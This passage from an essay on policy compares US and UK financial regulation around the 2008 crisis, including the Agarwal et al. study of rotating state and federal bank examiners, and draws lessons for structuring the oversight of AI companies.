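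Better supervision might not have saved the bank. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said it was "impossible to judge" whether it would have, according to *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008). Sants had an interest in saying so, but supervisors who had noticed the danger in 2006 would still have had to persuade a profitable bank to change its whole way of raising money.

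The United Kingdom was also less unified than it looked. The FSA supervised banks, but the Bank of England lent to them in an emergency and the Treasury decided whether to use public money. NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*, a report by the government's auditors, found that in 2004 the three had identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank. They did some work on these gaps but did not treat them as a priority, and the Treasury was stretched when the run on Northern Rock began three years later. This supports Goemans and colleagues' argument for preparing early, but it also shows that officials can easily study a danger without completing the expensive part of the preparation.

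Inattention to the greatest danger explains both countries' failures better than a shortage of staff does. Both agencies complained of having too few staff, yet the OTS spent time on AIG's savings bank while postponing work on the swaps, and the FSA had hundreds of supervisors it could have moved. The number of authorities does not fully explain either failure. Dividing supervision did particular harm in the United States, where companies could choose a weak agency and the agency had a financial reason to please them. The United Kingdom avoided that problem, but its single agency still neglected a bank whose weakness was fairly easy to understand.

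Politics probably influenced where that attention went. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that American regulators often had enough power but lacked the political will to use it, at a time when many officials trusted financial companies to police themselves. The FSA also believed that a company's own board and managers should be mainly responsible for its soundness, and it reaffirmed this approach even as it published its review (*Mondo Visione's UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*). A shared belief like this can mislead ten agencies as easily as one, causing a common-cause failure.

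### Reform in opposite directions

After the crisis, the United Kingdom created an agency, while the United States closed one, the OTS, through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act divided the OTS's work among the remaining regulators and set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the federal financial regulators meet under the Treasury secretary. The council can place a company under the Fed's supervision, even one that owns no bank, if the company's failure could threaten the financial system.

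In April 2013 the United Kingdom split the Financial Services Authority in two so that neither of its main jobs would distract from the other. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, now supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how companies treat their customers and behave in markets. In March 2025 the government announced a merger on a smaller scale, in which it would abolish the separate regulator for payment systems and move most of its work to the Financial Conduct Authority.

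These reforms are weak evidence about which structure works better, because politicians need to change something visible after a crisis and both countries also tightened their rules. The American change also left AIG for more than two years without a regulator overseeing all of its non-insurance financial business, according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), part of a report to Congress. The New York Fed took over in September 2012. According to ThinkAdvisor's *AIG has been federally regulated since September* (2012), it did so because AIG still owned a small thrift, which was also why the OTS had supervised the company.

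Banks could also still change supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues write that many small banks moved from federal to state charters, reportedly because the OTS merged into the OCC in October 2011. Closing the OTS, the weakest agency, therefore did not end competition among the rest.

### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing two countries cannot separate the effect of their agencies from the effects of the countries' other differences, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues' study of overlapping federal agencies was not an experiment either. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) had something close to an experiment because they used a rule under which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks.

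The rule followed from a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork. Each bank is examined every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size, with state examiners alternating with examiners from the Fed or the FDIC. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, the timing of federal exams doesn't depend on whether a bank is in trouble. If federal examiners regularly give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do, the difference must come largely from the examiners.

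Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), named after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Both sets of examiners apply the same standards. The 2013 version of the paper covers examinations from 1996 to 2010 and shows who changed the ratings.

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
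|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners on all six parts of the rating, and the gap was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal visit and improve after a state one.

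Banks responded to the difference by holding more capital, admitting to more bad loans and reporting lower profits in the periods after federal examinations. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. Yet banks' lending grew no more slowly under federal supervision, which is some evidence that the federal examiners were not needlessly harsh.

States whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners also had more bank failures. A bank was more likely to run into severe difficulty later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of such difficulty. These links do not prove that lenient supervision caused the trouble, since a state's economy could affect both its banks and its examiners.

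Before the alternating examinations began, state and federal examiners inspected these banks at the same time. The researchers found that after the change, compared with similar national banks and thrifts, the state banks' expenses fell, but their ratings improved and they held slightly less capital. The researchers assume that the stricter examiner had normally prevailed when both were present. If so, some of the apparent duplication had been useful, and removing it meant that a bank faced its tougher examiner only half as often.

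The strongest explanation for the states' softer ratings was concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its ratings and the federal ones was about 50% wider. State examiners may have wanted to protect local jobs and lending, but this made them most lenient when banks were most likely to be in danger.

States that spent a larger share of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. States with more examiners per bank, or larger budgets relative to the assets they supervised, were no closer. An AI authority that doubled its staff by hiring people who had never tested a frontier model might likewise see little improvement at first.

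Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners more often moved into private finance were stricter, perhaps because those states employed better examiners. This makes it harder to blame state leniency on corruption, but it doesn't rule out the kind of pressure that made the OTS reluctant to act against Washington Mutual.

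The study covers mostly small, healthy banks. The rotation excluded banks with ratings worse than 2 and state banks in the Federal Reserve System with more than $10 billion in assets, so the findings may not apply to companies as large and complicated as AIG. The researchers also say that they cannot directly tell whether a country is better off with competing regulators. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), by other economists, uses the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision during the crisis.

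The findings suggest that copying laws may not solve fragmentation. California, New York and Illinois have similar AI laws, but the offices there could enforce them very differently. A state whose economy depended on an AI company might be slow to punish it, especially in a recession. National authorities in the EU could be just as slow to punish a local company they hoped would compete with American ones.

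Agarwal and colleagues suggest keeping both levels of supervision in European banking. National supervisors would still do much of the work because they know their banks best, but the rules would include triggers that let a more distant authority step in, particularly during hard times and at the largest banks. For AI, the trigger could be a serious incident or a missed deadline. Legislators would have to choose it beforehand, since a local authority that wanted to protect a company would have little reason to ask for help.
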